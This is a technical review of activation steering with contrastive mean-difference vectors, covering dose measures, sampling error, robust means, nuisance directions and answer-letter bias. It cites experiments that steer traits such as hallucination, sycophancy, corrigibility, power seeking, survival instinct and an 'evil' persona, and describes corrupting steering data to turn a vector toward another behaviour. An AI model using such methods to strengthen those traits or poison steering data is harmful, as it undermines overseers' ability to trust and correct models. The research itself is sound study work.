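# Contrastive mean directions for steering language models: estimators, normalisation and the dose problem

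## Steering vectors, coefficients and the residual stream

Activation steering changes the behaviour of a trained language model without retraining it or rewording the prompt. While the model generates text, a program adds a fixed vector, called the steering vector, to the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally. Depending on the vector, the text becomes, for example, more flattering or more prone to refusals or invented facts. Subtracting the vector often has the opposite effect. To obtain a steering vector, experimenters usually take one set of texts that shows a trait and another that does not, run both through the model, average the activations over each set and subtract one average from the other.

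### Inside a transformer

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Nearly all of these models are transformers, which are stacks of layers. In each layer, an attention block moves information between token positions and a feed-forward block processes each position separately. At every position the model keeps a vector called the residual stream. Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, describe the computation as repeated addition to this vector. It starts as the token's embedding (its entry in a learned table of vectors), each layer computes something from the current vector and adds the result, and the model decodes the final vector into a prediction. In GPT-2-XL, OpenAI's 1.5-billion-parameter model from 2019, the vector has 1,600 entries.

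Decoding multiplies the final vector by an output matrix, which gives each token in the vocabulary a score called a logit. Exponentiating the logits and dividing each result by the sum of the exponentials gives the probabilities for the next token, so the difference between two tokens' logits is the logarithm of the odds between them.

Before each block, the model rescales a copy of the residual stream to a standard size, which matters a great deal for steering. RMS normalisation divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries and then multiplies each entry by a learned weight. GPT-2 uses layer normalisation, which is similar but first subtracts the mean of the entries. Doubling the stream's length without changing its direction therefore hardly changes the block's input. The model then adds the block's output to the original stream without rescaling either.

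Adding a vector to this stream makes sense only if directions in it correspond to properties of the text. According to the linear representation hypothesis, a high-level property such as sentiment has a direction that stays roughly the same whatever the text is about. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, count successful steering as evidence for this hypothesis. A classifier that detects love or hate in the activations shows that the information is present, and getting more loving text by adding the direction shows that the model also uses it, at least on the prompts they examined.

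### The method, with one trait worked through

The experimenter picks a layer, runs every positive text through the model, and records the residual stream at that layer, either at one chosen token or averaged over several. The negative texts get the same treatment. Write μ₊ for the mean over the positive set and μ₋ for the mean over the negative set. The mean-difference vector is

v = μ₊ − μ₋

and steering consists of replacing the residual stream h at that layer, during generation, by

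h ← h + αv

where α is the coefficient. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, state the method in this form. A negative α pushes away from the trait. If each positive text has a negative twin, the sets are matched, and the difference of the two means equals the mean of the differences within pairs.

Hallucination, the habit of presenting invented facts as true, makes a convenient example. It is one of seven behaviours that Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, steered in Llama 2 Chat, Meta's conversational model of that year. Their texts are multiple-choice questions with the answer letter already filled in. Two of them concern the Marauder's Map, a magical object from the Harry Potter novels:

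| Question | Positive text ends with | Negative text ends with |
|---|---|---|
| Did the map play a role in the United States entering the First World War? | B: yes, it influenced the decision | A: no, the map is fictional |
| Given the map's involvement in that decision, what evidence supports its influence? | B: it provided valuable intelligence | A: the assumption is baseless |

The question contains both answer options, so the two texts in a pair differ only in their final letter. Panickssery and colleagues recorded the residual stream at that letter and averaged the differences over 1,000 pairs. Subtraction removes the topic, wording and format, which the two texts share, and leaves the effect of having chosen the hallucinating answer, plus some sampling error. In the two pairs above, it also leaves the difference between the letters A and B, which cancels over the whole set only if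 the hallucinating answer is A as often as it is B.

They then added the vector at every token position after the prompt. In the 13-billion-parameter model, at layer 13 and with no system prompt, the average probability of the hallucinating answer on 50 held-out questions was 0.54 without steering, 0.78 at coefficient 1 and 0.42 at coefficient −1. These are three points on a dose-response curve, which plots a measured effect against the amount of steering.

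### Four quantities that go by the name of strength

Papers call the amount of steering its strength, scale, magnitude or multiplier, and these words refer to at least four different quantities.

The experimenter chooses the coefficient α, and the data determine the vector's length ‖v‖, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The displacement, |α|‖v‖, is how far the residual stream moves. Dividing the displacement by the typical length of the residual stream at that layer gives the relative dose, η.

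Suppose v has length 4 and the experimenter adds it with coefficient 2. A colleague prefers to work with the unit direction, which is v divided by its own length, and uses coefficient 8. Since 2v = 8 × (v/4), the two programs add exactly the same numbers to the model. With a residual stream of typical length 40, the accounts compare as follows:

| Quantity | Vector with its length kept | Unit direction |
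|---|---|---|
| Coefficient, α | 2 | 8 |
| Length of the vector | 4 | 1 |
| Displacement | 8 | 8 |
| Relative dose, η | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Comparing the two experiments by coefficient would make the second seem four times as strong. It is just as easy to mistake different doses for equal ones. If the same displacement of 8 is added at a layer where the typical length is 80, the relative dose is 0.1, although the first three rows have not changed. The ratio matters because the stream is normalised before it enters the next block. Scaling h and αv by the same factor gives that block practically the same input, but lengthening h alone means the added vector turns the stream through a smaller angle. The residual stream generally grows with depth, so the same displacement often gives different relative doses at different layers.

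Turner and colleagues made an early measurement of this kind. They took the difference between the activations for "Anger" and "Calm" at layer 20 of GPT-2-XL and divided its length by that of the residual stream on an ordinary prompt. At coefficient 1, the ratio was close to one. The vector steered the model at coefficient 10, a relative dose of nearly 10. They roughly estimated that about 90% of the normalised stream then came from the added vector and the rest from the prompt, and were surprised that the model still wrote sensible text. They also steered the same model with coefficient 15 at layer 6 (praise against hurt) and coefficient 1 at layer 23 (a conspiracy theory). The coefficients alone are not enough to rank these interventions by size.

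The length of v can also change for reasons that have little to do with the trait. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2025) describes a common shortcut for cases without matched negatives, which is to use the whole dataset, positives included, as the negative set. If p is the share of positives and μ₋ is the mean over the texts that lack the trait, the overall mean is pμ₊ + (1 − p)μ₋. Subtracting it from μ₊ leaves (1 − p)(μ₊ − μ₋), which has the same direction as μ₊ − μ₋ but is only 1 − p times as long. If a quarter of the dataset is positive, coefficient 1 produces three quarters of the displacement it would produce with a clean negative set.

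Venhoff and colleagues rescale each vector to the length of the mean activation at its layer. Panickssery and colleagues give their vectors a common length across behaviours but preserve the differences in length across layers. Li and colleagues measure the coefficient α in standard deviations of the activations along the chosen direction. A coefficient of 1 therefore means something different in each paper.

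### Gain

Equal displacements can have unequal effects because the rest of the model is more sensitive to some directions than to others. The gain is the first-order change in the output logits per unit of displacement along a direction, at a given layer and for a given prompt. Suppose moving the residual stream by one unit along some direction raises the logit of "B" relative to that of "A" by 0.3. If the effect stays approximately linear, a displacement of 8 raises the relative logit by about 2.4, which multiplies the odds of B over A by about 11.

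Taimeskhanov and colleagues analyse a simplified model in which the gain is easy to write down. A single matrix W maps the representation directly to logits, so steering changes the logits by exactly αWv for every prompt and dose. In a full transformer, the later layers and their normalisation steps lie between the added vector and the logits, so the gain depends on the layer and the prompt, and it describes only the start of the dose-response curve.

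The Llama 2 results give a rough idea of how much the effect of a fixed displacement can vary between behaviours. The vectors had the same length, so coefficient 1 at layer 13 gave a displacement of the same size for all seven behaviours. Without a system prompt, it raised the 13-billion-parameter model's score for corrigibility (willingness to accept correction) from 0.57 to 0.83. The score for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) fell from 0.63 to 0.60, and also fell at coefficient −1. These scores are average probabilities from different starting points, so they do not measure gain directly. A poor sycophancy vector would also explain the sycophancy result, though a difference in displacement cannot.

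### From one prompt pair to automated prompts

Steering by vector arithmetic is older than large language models. Turner and colleagues trace it to word embeddings, where adding and subtracting word vectors solves some analogies, and to image generators, where researchers found a direction that corresponds to smiling. Subramani and colleagues extracted steering vectors for language models in 2022, but they had to run an optimisation procedure for each vector. Activation Addition, which Turner and colleagues published in 2023, replaced the optimisation with a subtraction. It takes a single pair of prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", and pads them to the same number of tokens. It then subtracts their activations position by position at one layer, multiplies the result by a coefficient, and adds it to the first positions of the user's prompt. The unsteered model continued "I hate you because"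 with an insult, but with this vector it continued with "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever". Turner and colleagues report that adding only the positive prompt's activations works less well, though the evidence they print is one failed completion.

Two related lines of work appeared the same year. Li and colleagues developed inference-time intervention to make models more truthful by changing the outputs of attention heads, the parallel components of an attention block, instead of the whole residual stream. They trained a small linear classifier on each head's output to separate true answers from false ones, kept the heads where it did best, and shifted those heads' outputs at every generated token. On TruthfulQA, 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, this raised the truthfulness of the Alpaca model from 32.5% to 65.1%. They also found a trade-off between truthfulness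 and helpfulness, which they managed by tuning α. Representation engineering, by Andy Zou and colleagues, was a broader programme. Panickssery and colleagues summarise it as several techniques, including the mean difference, for locating and extracting representations of concepts such as honesty and emotions.

Contrastive Activation Addition, the source of the Marauder's Map pairs, used between 290 and 1,000 pairs per behaviour instead of one, on the reasoning that averaging over many varied pairs reduces noise. It appeared in December 2023, but later papers usually cite the 2024 version as Rimsky et al., using another surname of its first author. The method's simplicity helped it spread, since computing a vector took less than five minutes on one graphics processor and required no gradients.

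People still had to write or collect the pairs. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025), a post that accompanies a paper by Chen and colleagues, automated most of that work. Its pipeline takes a trait's name and a plain-language description, generates prompts that elicit the trait and its opposite, and computes the difference between the average activations over the two kinds of response. *Steering at the Source* (2026) builds persona vectors from matched system prompts. For the trait "evil", one prompt asks for malice and a focus on causing suffering, and the matching prompt asks for ethical answers that serve human wellbeing. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) adapts the method to models without chat training, using five such pairs of instructions and 20 questions per trait. It uses a separate set of 20 questions for evaluation, with an automated judge to score the trait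 and another prompt to score the text's coherence.

The coherence score is needed because too much steering ruins the output. Panickssery and colleagues saw text quality fall at larger coefficients, so they restricted their range. They had first compared all layers at one coefficient, then varied the coefficient at the best layer. This gave them an operating point, the layer and coefficient at which an experimenter finally uses or judges a vector. They concede that the procedure may have favoured the wrong layer, since each layer might have needed its own coefficient. In this kind of steering, the choice of coefficient can distort the evidence about which vector to add.

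## The mean difference as an estimate: what it optimises and how noisy it is

Panickssery and colleagues computed their hallucination vector from a sample of a thousand questions about invented facts, and a different sample would have given a slightly different vector. Their mean difference is therefore an estimate of the vector that an unlimited supply of such questions would give. From here on, v stands for that ideal vector and v̂ for the estimate from N pairs. An error in the direction of v̂ changes what the steering promotes, and an error in its length changes the dose at any given coefficient.

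### What pairing does

Let p₁, …, p_N be the activations for the positive texts and n₁, …, n_N those for their negative twins. Then

v̂ = [(p₁ − n₁) + … + (p_N − n_N)]/N = (p₁ + … + p_N)/N − (n₁ + … + n_N)/N

For matched sets, averaging the differences between pairs gives the same vector as subtracting the mean of the negatives from the mean of the positives, because both calculations add up the same terms in a different order. Shuffling the negatives after recording them, so that every positive is paired with the wrong negative, therefore doesn't change the vector. Braun (2025) also makes this point in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*.

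Pairing matters earlier, when the experimenter picks the texts. Activations vary from text to text because of topic, wording and format, and this variation is the source of the error. A covariance matrix describes it, and the trace of that matrix, written tr, is the sum of the variances of all the vector's entries. If Σ is the covariance of the differences within pairs, then

tr(Σ) = tr(Σ₊) + tr(Σ₋) − 2 tr(C)

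where Σ₊ and Σ₋ are the covariances of the positive and negative activations, and C is the covariance between a positive and its twin. For unrelated texts C is zero. Suppose each set has a total variance of 1,000, of which 800 comes from the topic, and twins share their topic. Matched pairs then give tr(Σ) = 400, and unrelated texts give 2,000. A hundred matched pairs are as precise as 500 positives with 500 unrelated negatives.

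Pairing increases noise when the two texts in a pair systematically differ in something irrelevant. In the multiple-choice pairs, one text ends in A and the other in B. If the letter moves some entry of the activation by +a or −a, the difference within a pair is always ±2a, with variance 4a², whereas two independently chosen letters would contribute only 2a². Pairing therefore doubles this part of the variance unless the experimenter balances the letters exactly.

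### What the mean difference optimises

Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, give a formal reason for using the mean difference. They look for the one vector u which, added to every negative activation, brings it as close as possible to its positive twin, and they measure closeness by the expected squared distance. Write d for the difference within a pair. It varies around its mean v, and the objective splits into two parts:

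E‖d − u‖² = tr(Σ) + ‖v − u‖²

The cross term disappears because d − v averages to zero. Only the second part depends on u, and it is zero when u = v. Im and Li get the same answer by setting the gradient, 2u − 2E[d], to zero and noting that the objective is convex. The mean minimises the expected squared distance to any random vector, so the argument is not specific to language models.

The theorem fixes the length as well as the direction, because the optimum is v with coefficient 1. Im and Li still tried six multipliers between 0.5 and 3 on validation questions and kept the best one. This was reasonable, because the objective measures only how close the shifted activations are to the positive ones. Whether the model then behaves as it does on the positive texts has to be tested separately.

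In one experiment, Im and Li took the test questions on which the unsteered model already preferred the answer that showed the trait, and steered towards the trait anyway. The average probability of that answer fell for all seven behaviours, by between 7 and 53 percentage points. The vector did well over the whole test set only because it helped so much on the other questions. Im and Li point out that the objective covers only moving activations from negative to positive, so it doesn't penalise pushing an already positive activation further.

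Squared distance also weights every direction equally, although the gain differs between directions. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) examines this through the steering Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of a behavioural loss with respect to the steering vector. The "sharp" directions, along which the loss curves most, account for only 1–5% of the mean-difference vector's squared length, so removing them would hardly affect Im and Li's objective. Yet steering along them reversed the intended behaviour in every condition tested, for 53–100% of inputs.

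In *Genesis Steering*, Bodin, Aubinais and colleagues (2026) prove that the mean difference is optimal in another sense, as the direction that moves an activation across the boundary between two classes, such as refusing and complying, with the least displacement. They assume that the activations form an elliptical cloud and that a flat boundary, perpendicular to one of the cloud's axes, separates the classes. By symmetry, the two class means are then equal in every direction perpendicular to that axis, so the mean difference points straight across the boundary. They call the assumption about the axis mild, but the result depends on it. If the boundary is tilted relative to the axes, the mean difference leans towards the directions in which activations vary most and is no longer the shortest route across.

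### Sampling error

With N independent pairs, v̂ = v + e, where the error e averages to zero and has covariance Σ/N. Squaring the length gives

E‖v̂‖² = ‖v‖² + tr(Σ)/N

because the cross term again averages to zero. Errors in thousands of entries add up to extra length, whatever their signs. They also turn the vector. When the noise is spread over many dimensions, nearly all of e is perpendicular to v, and the cosine between the estimate and the ideal vector is about ‖v‖/‖v̂‖.

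For an ideal vector of length 4 and a total variance of 400, the typical values are:

| Pairs, N | Length of v̂ | Part perpendicular to v | Cosine with v |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7.5 | 6.3 | 0.53 |
| 100 | 4.5 | 2.0 | 0.89 |
| 500 | 4.1 | 0.9 | 0.98 |

At coefficient 1, all three estimates push the residual stream by about 4 along v, since the error is as likely to shorten that component as to lengthen it. The small sample also adds a push perpendicular to v, which in the first row is longer than the intended one.

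Rescaling the estimate to unit length removes the extra length but not the error in its direction. At a displacement of 8, the estimate from 10 pairs moves the stream only 4.3 along v, while the estimate from 500 pairs moves it 7.8. A comparison at equal displacement therefore puts the smaller sample at a disadvantage. A comparison at equal coefficient avoids this but gives the smaller sample a larger total displacement. An experimenter can correct the estimated length by computing tr(Σ)/N from the sample and subtracting it from ‖v̂‖², but there is no such simple correction for the direction.

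Steering tolerates some error in direction. In *Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering*, Anderson, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) added artificial outliers to the activations to rotate the steering vector by chosen angles. Steering weakened as the angle grew, though results varied widely between runs. They conclude that a cone of directions around the clean direction works.

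### How many pairs are enough

Braun measured how the vector converges as pairs are added, using layer 13 of Llama 2 7B Chat and 36 sets of questions about a model's behaviour and personality. For each set, he computed a reference vector from 500 pairs. He then drew 25 random subsets at each of several sizes, from 15 to 150 pairs, and took the cosine between each subset's vector and the reference. For most sets, the cosine exceeded 0.9 at 100 pairs and 0.95 at 150. Braun concluded that about 150 pairs are enough for most behaviours, and used 250 himself.

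These cosines somewhat overstate the accuracy of the subset estimates, because the subsets come from the same 500 pairs as the reference and share its errors. In the worked example, an estimate from 150 pairs would have a cosine of about 0.95 with the reference but only 0.93 with the ideal vector. An estimate from all 500 pairs is the reference itself, so their cosine would be exactly 1, while its cosine with the ideal vector would be 0.98.

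Braun also measured the ratio of each single difference's length to the steering vector's length, which allows a direct estimate of the noise. The ratio averaged about 2 for the behaviours that steered best and more than 4 for those that steered worst. Since a single difference is the case N = 1, its squared length is about ‖v‖² + tr(Σ), so tr(Σ) is roughly 3‖v‖² at a ratio of 2 and 15‖v‖² at a ratio of 4. Ten pairs then give a cosine of about 0.88 at a ratio of 2 and 0.63 at a ratio of 4, where reaching 0.95 takes about 140 pairs. This agrees with Braun's observation that the more steerable behaviours converged faster. The worked example has a ratio of about 5, which puts it with the behaviours that steered worst.

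Adding pairs does not make steering reliable, though. With 250 pairs, even a behaviour with a ratio of 4 should have a cosine of about 0.97, yet steering still moved roughly a third of Braun's test samples the wrong way. The share ranged from 3% to 50% across the sets. This may be because tr(Σ) is also the error that remains in Im and Li's objective after the best possible shift. Collecting more pairs shrinks tr(Σ)/N but does not reduce tr(Σ). When the differences vary widely from pair to pair, the mean takes more pairs to estimate and, even once known, describes individual pairs poorly. Braun similarly concludes that one constant shift is too simple for some behaviours.

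Fast convergence does not guarantee good steering. When Braun replaced the filled-in answers with instructions that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour, ten pairs were enough to reach a cosine above 0.95 on most sets, but these vectors steered no better on average than the ones that converged slowly.

### More data and larger coefficients

In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (also circulated as *What Can We Actually Steer?*), Bas and Novak (2025) varied both the amount of data and the coefficient. They steered Llama 3.1 8B at layer 15 and scored the answers with GPT-4.1. With few examples, trait expression peaked at a low coefficient. With more examples, it kept rising as the coefficient grew, and text quality collapsed at a higher coefficient. The raw difference between positive and negative activations shrank as the sample grew, which they attribute to regression to the mean.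 They plot the result for one persona, "Vegan", and give no figures for the shrinkage.

By their description, they multiplied the mean difference by a coefficient and added it without normalisation. If so, the derivation explains the shrinkage and part of the shift in the best coefficient. Suppose the text becomes incoherent once the total displacement reaches 15 in any direction. In the worked example, the vector from 10 pairs reaches that limit at coefficient 2, when it has moved the stream 8 along v. The vector from 500 pairs reaches it at about 3.7, when it has moved the stream almost 15 along v. The larger sample therefore allows a higher coefficient and produces more of the trait before the text becomes incoherent.

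The argument depends heavily on this supposition. If only the push along v mattered, the best coefficient would not depend on the sample size, because coefficient 1 gives the same average push along v at every N. The derivation does not quantify the harm from sideways movement or explain why trait expression eventually falls even with a good vector. Plotting the same curves against displacement instead of the coefficient would show how much of the shift comes from length alone.

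Bas and Novak also write that ten examples are enough to capture the direction and that using a hundred or more mainly reduces noise. This is nearly right for an easily steered behaviour but wrong for a difficult one, judging by the estimates from Braun's data.

Their main vectors have a further problem, which other persona vectors share. Bas and Novak combined five positive and five negative prompts with 20 questions each, which gives 100 pairs but only five independent pairs of instructions. If 100 of the total variance of 400 comes from the choice of instructions and the rest is independent from pair to pair, the squared error is 100/5 + 300/100 = 23, against 4 for 100 independent pairs. The cosine drops from 0.89 to 0.64. Only more pairs of instructions can reduce the first term. Comparing subsets of the 100 pairs would not reveal this error, because they all use the same five pairs of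 instructions.

### Corrupted examples and robust means

Sampling error fades as N grows, but the effect of bad examples does not. Anderson and colleagues corrupted a growing share of 800 training pairs for each of six behaviours, including power seeking and survival instinct, in three models with 3 to 7 billion parameters. They replaced texts with random characters, swapped the positive and negative labels, or put in pairs belonging to another behaviour. If a share ε of the pairs is bad, the average result follows from the formula for the mean:

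| Corruption | Expected vector | With 30% bad pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Random text in both sets | (1 − ε)v | 0.7v |
| Labels swapped | (1 − 2ε)v | 0.4v |
| Pairs for another behaviour, with vector w | (1 − ε)v + εw | 0.7v + 0.3w |

The first row assumes that random text has the same mean activation in both sets. The measured vectors fit the pattern. Random text shortened the vector but hardly changed its direction. Swapped labels shortened it much more, and pairs from another behaviour turned it towards that behaviour.

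Steering mostly survived corruption of 10–20% of the data. Above that, swapped labels weakened it considerably, but much of the weakening came from a smaller dose. Anderson and colleagues chose the coefficient on the clean vector and kept it for all the corrupted ones, so a vector that had shrunk to 0.4v produced only 0.4 of the displacement. They note that steering would be almost immune to this kind of corruption if the length were retuned. Pairs from another behaviour are more worrying, because a larger coefficient also amplifies the unwanted trait, and the main trait may still look normal. Raising the training set to 8,068 pairs made the results less variable but did not remove the effect of the corruption.

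Robust estimators of the mean limit the influence of bad examples. A method by Lee and Valiant worked best. It uses the ordinary mean to find the centre of the data, gives points outside the central region less weight the further out they lie, and averages again. When up to 30% of the data was corrupted with random text, it matched the clean vector, and when labels were swapped, it restored most of the lost steering. On clean data it changed almost nothing. It was less dependable when the injected behaviour resembled the intended one. In one such case it treated the genuine examples as outliers and moved the vector closer to the wrong behaviour.

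The other robust means that Anderson and colleagues tried hardly differed from the plain mean. One of them, quantum entropy scoring, often found no outliers at all. They suspect that the activations are too far from the bell-shaped distributions these methods assume, and that there are too few examples for so many dimensions. They also found that, for matched pairs, the robust mean of the differences does not equal the difference of the robust means, as it would with plain means. Taking differences first brought no consistent gain and usually removed less of the corruption.

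Extreme activations can distort a mean even when every label is right. They affect the geometric median less, because it minimises the total distance to the data rather than the total squared distance. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares the mean and the geometric median in 19 models. The two agreed closely in 15. In the other four, a few tokens with huge activations made the mean 1.7 to 5.5 times as long as the median, and in three of those they also changed its direction sharply. These four were image models and text encoders, not the text generators that people usually steer. The comparison also concerns a single mean, and subtracting two means cancels the effect of such outliers if they are equally common and equally large in both sets.

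Other repairs change the content of the vector. *Enhancing LLM Steering through Sparse Autoencoder-Based Vector Refinement* (2025) uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into many separate features. It subtracts features it identifies as noise from the mean difference and adds relevant ones that were missing from the examples. Each of the three parts has its own scaling factor, so the repair changes the vector's length as well as its direction.

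Bodin and colleagues filter the examples instead. Their analysis assumes that a share π of the examples comes from the right source, the model's own fine-tuning data, and that the rest are off by μ on average. The mean of a set is then wrong by (1 − π)μ at any sample size. If half the examples are wrong, and a filter keeps 80% of the right ones and 10% of the wrong ones, the error falls to 22% of what it was. They filtered with scores that estimate whether a model saw a text in training. On Tülu-3-8B, whose fine-tuning data are public, the top-ranked examples steered about as well as random subsets of the same size. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where none of the candidate examples were known to come from the model's training, the top-ranked examples steered worse than random ones.

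## How the choice of prompts and tokens changes the vector

Even with correct labels and unlimited data, a steering vector can point in the wrong direction. The mean difference contains every average difference between the positive and negative texts, whether or not it relates to the trait. *AutoLexSteer* (Wang, Cowley and colleagues, 2026) lists the usual unwanted, or nuisance, differences: length, syntax, vocabulary, answer format and task framing.

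### Concept and nuisance

Write the ideal vector as v = c + b, where c is the part due to the trait and b is the part due to everything else. The estimate from N pairs is then

v̂ = c + b + e

where the sampling error e shrinks as N grows but b does not.

A small imbalance is enough for b to dominate. Suppose that, in the multiple-choice pairs, choosing the answer showing the trait moves the activation by 2, and changing the letter from A to B moves it by 20 in a perpendicular direction. If the answer showing the trait is B in 60% of the pairs, the letter contributes 0.6 × 20 − 0.4 × 20 = 4 to the mean difference, twice as much as the trait.

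| Share of pairs in which the trait's answer is B | Length of b | Length of v | Cosine between v and c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 2.0 | 1.00 |
| 55% | 2 | 2.8 | 0.71 |
| 60% | 4 | 4.5 | 0.45 |
| 100% | 20 | 20.1 | 0.10 |

In the 60% case, coefficient 1 still moves the residual stream by 2 along c, but also moves it by 4 towards the letter B. If the experimenter rescales the vector to give a displacement of 8, the stream moves 3.6 along c and 7.2 towards B. A convergence test would not reveal the problem, since b is the same on average in every subset.

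A push towards the answer letter B may hardly affect an essay, but it matters a great deal in a multiple-choice test. It even improves the score if the test questions have the same imbalance as the training pairs.

### The negative set

Subtraction also has to remove a shared average component, m, which is much larger than the effect of a letter. Activations from unrelated texts usually point in broadly similar directions because they all contain m. Suppose m has length 38 and the trait adds a perpendicular vector, c, of length 4. The mean over the positive texts alone then has a cosine of only 0.10 with c, and adding it to the stream would mostly add more of m. Subtracting a second mean that contains the same m leaves c. The m in the two means must match closely, since a 10% mismatch leaves a vector of length 3.8, almost as long as c. Because m varies with the layer, token position and chat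 formatting, these must be the same for both sets of activations.

Any broad sample of text can supply an estimate of m. In 2023, Jorgensen and colleagues proposed subtracting the mean over a general corpus, which they called mean-centring, so that the experimenter needs only positive examples. Venhoff and colleagues do something similar when they subtract the mean of their whole dataset, which they say reduces the influence of general model biases. The common choices differ in how much they cancel besides m:

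| Negative set | What largely cancels | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Opposite trait, same instructions otherwise | m, format, topic | The trait, and the reverse of its opposite |
| Neutral text in the same format | m, format | The trait, and other differences from neutral text, such as emotional tone |
| Samples from an empty prompt | m | The trait, and the positive set's format, topic and style |
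| Mean of a general corpus | m | The same, relative to that corpus |

The opposite trait cancels the most, but it also builds one particular alternative into the vector. Taimeskhanov and colleagues give a toy example in which this effect can be calculated. The vocabulary has three lowercase, three uppercase and three Greek letters, and the aim is to steer towards lowercase. In their simplified model, steering multiplies each token's probability by exp(αM) and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. M is the token's average log-probability after the positive contexts minus its average log-probability after the negative ones.

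Suppose each letter has probability 1/4 after text of its own kind and 1/24 after any other text. The contrastive negatives are all uppercase, and the random ones are half uppercase and half Greek. At coefficient 1, the formula gives these probabilities that the next letter is lowercase:

| Preceding text | Unsteered | Contrastive negatives | Random negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uppercase | 12.5% | 75% | 68% |
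| Greek | 12.5% | 49% | 68% |

The contrastive vector works better where the model would otherwise have written the opposite, and worse elsewhere.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues also tried both kinds of negatives in real language models. Gemma 3 12B generated 500 positive texts for each trait. For the contrastive negatives, it generated 500 more from the same instructions with the trait negated. For the random negatives, the model to be steered generated 500 texts from an empty prompt, a method the researchers believe is new. With both kinds of negatives, the next-token probabilities of most tracked tokens peaked and then fell as the coefficient rose, while a few kept rising. The tracked tokens were those most probable at coefficient 200, where the added vector overwhelms the prompt, so they mainly reflect the vector's content. Many were related to the trait, even with random negatives.

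These curves do not show which vector steers better at a given displacement. The random set also leaves an avoidable nuisance difference in format. The instructions for the positive texts called for a definition followed by first-person examples, and text from an empty prompt rarely has that format.

### Where the activations are read

The token position changes both c and b. At the answer letter, the two texts contain different tokens, and the model has already processed the answer and is about to predict the closing bracket. At the last token of the prompt, the model is about to generate an answer, and the token is the same in both texts, so its identity cancels. The prompts must then differ elsewhere, usually in an instruction that encourages or discourages the trait, and the instruction's wording becomes part of b. Averaging over the whole response dilutes the effect of single words but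 includes any difference in length, topic or style.

Braun compared the first two positions using seven prompt formats, which combined filled-in answers, instructions and worked examples. Vectors for the same behaviour had cosines between 0.07 and 0.86, with the highest values between the most similar formats. Braun suggests that vectors read before and after the answer differ because producing an answer takes different computations from producing the token that follows it. All seven formats still steered about equally well on average, and none was consistently the best.

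A cosine of 0.07 means the vectors are almost perpendicular. If they share only c, and their nuisance parts are perpendicular to c and to each other, the cosine between them is the product of their cosines with c. If those two cosines are equal, each is only about 0.26, and most of each vector is nuisance. If that nuisance had no effect on the answers, the vectors should succeed on the same questions, but they did not. Different formats did well on the same datasets, with correlations above 0.8 for many pairs, but correlations across individual questions were mixed and sometimes negative. Either the nuisance parts affect the answers too, or several directions in the model can produce the same behaviour.

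Nuisance may also explain why Braun's instruction-based vectors converged within ten pairs but steered no better. Because the same instructions recur with many questions, much of the effect of their wording is constant, so it adds to b instead of to the variation between pairs.

The choice of token positions also affects the vector's length. If a trait shows in only a third of a response's tokens, averaging over the whole response makes c a third as long as it is at those tokens, so a coefficient of 1 pushes the stream only a third as far along it. Venhoff and colleagues average over a shorter span to study behaviours such as backtracking, when a reasoning model abandons one approach for another. GPT-4o marked where each behaviour occurred, and they averaged over the marked passage and the token before it, up to ten tokens, to capture both the decision to begin and the behaviour itself. A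 short span gives individual words more influence. In early layers, their vectors correlated strongly with the embeddings of particular tokens. They took this to mean that the vectors there mainly represented words, so they avoided those layers.

### Balanced letters and answers that move the wrong way

Balancing the answer letters removes their average effect from the vector, but steering can still favour one letter. Tan, Chanin and colleagues showed this in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024), using 40 datasets and two chat models, Llama 2 7B and Qwen 1.5 14B. They assigned the trait's answer equally often to A and B and, where it applied, to Yes and No. They varied the coefficient from −1.5 to 1.5 and measured the logit of the trait's answer minus that of the other answer. Their measure of steerability is the slope of this difference against the coefficient.

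The slopes varied widely from question to question within each dataset. In several datasets, almost half the questions had a negative slope, so steering towards the trait made the answer matching that trait less likely. Datasets where steering worked poorly overall often had two separate clusters of questions.

In some datasets, the answer's letter or wording explained much of the variance in how well steering worked, and in others it explained little. On one dataset about corrigibility, steering worked better when the corrigible answer was B, and on one about self-awareness it worked better when the answer expressing the trait was A. Yes was generally easier to steer towards than No.

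Such a bias can reverse the effect on half the questions. Suppose a vector raises the logit difference by 0.5 in favour of the trait's answer and by 1 in favour of B, whatever B says. The total change is then +1.5 when the trait's answer is B and −0.5 when it is A. The average is still positive, but steering fails on every question where the trait's answer is A. Balanced training pairs cannot rule this out, because they equalise the letters only at the layer where the experimenter records the activations. Later layers turn the vector into logits and may raise one letter's logit more than the other's. Tan and colleagues add that correcting the model's initial preference for a letter doesn't help, since the bias is in how much steering changes the logits.

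They also took vectors from ordinary prompts and used them alongside instructions that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. Steering usually still worked well on the datasets where it had worked well before, but it was weaker on average, especially in Qwen. The vectors transferred better when the unsteered model behaved similarly under both prompts. This limits their use, because people often steer to get behaviour that the model doesn't normally show.

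### Predicting unreliability from the activations

Braun looked for signs in the training activations of his 36 datasets that steering would work poorly, and tested each vector on 500 held-out questions. One of his measures, directional agreement, is the average cosine between the difference within a single pair and the steering vector. It roughly equals the steering vector's length divided by the length of a single difference. He found that a single difference was 2 times as long as the steering vector for the most steerable behaviours and 4 times as long for the least steerable, so their directional agreement was about 0.5 and 0.25.

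His other measure is separability. He projected the activations onto the line through the two class means and computed

d′ = |mean₊ − mean₋| / √[(variance₊ + variance₋)/2]

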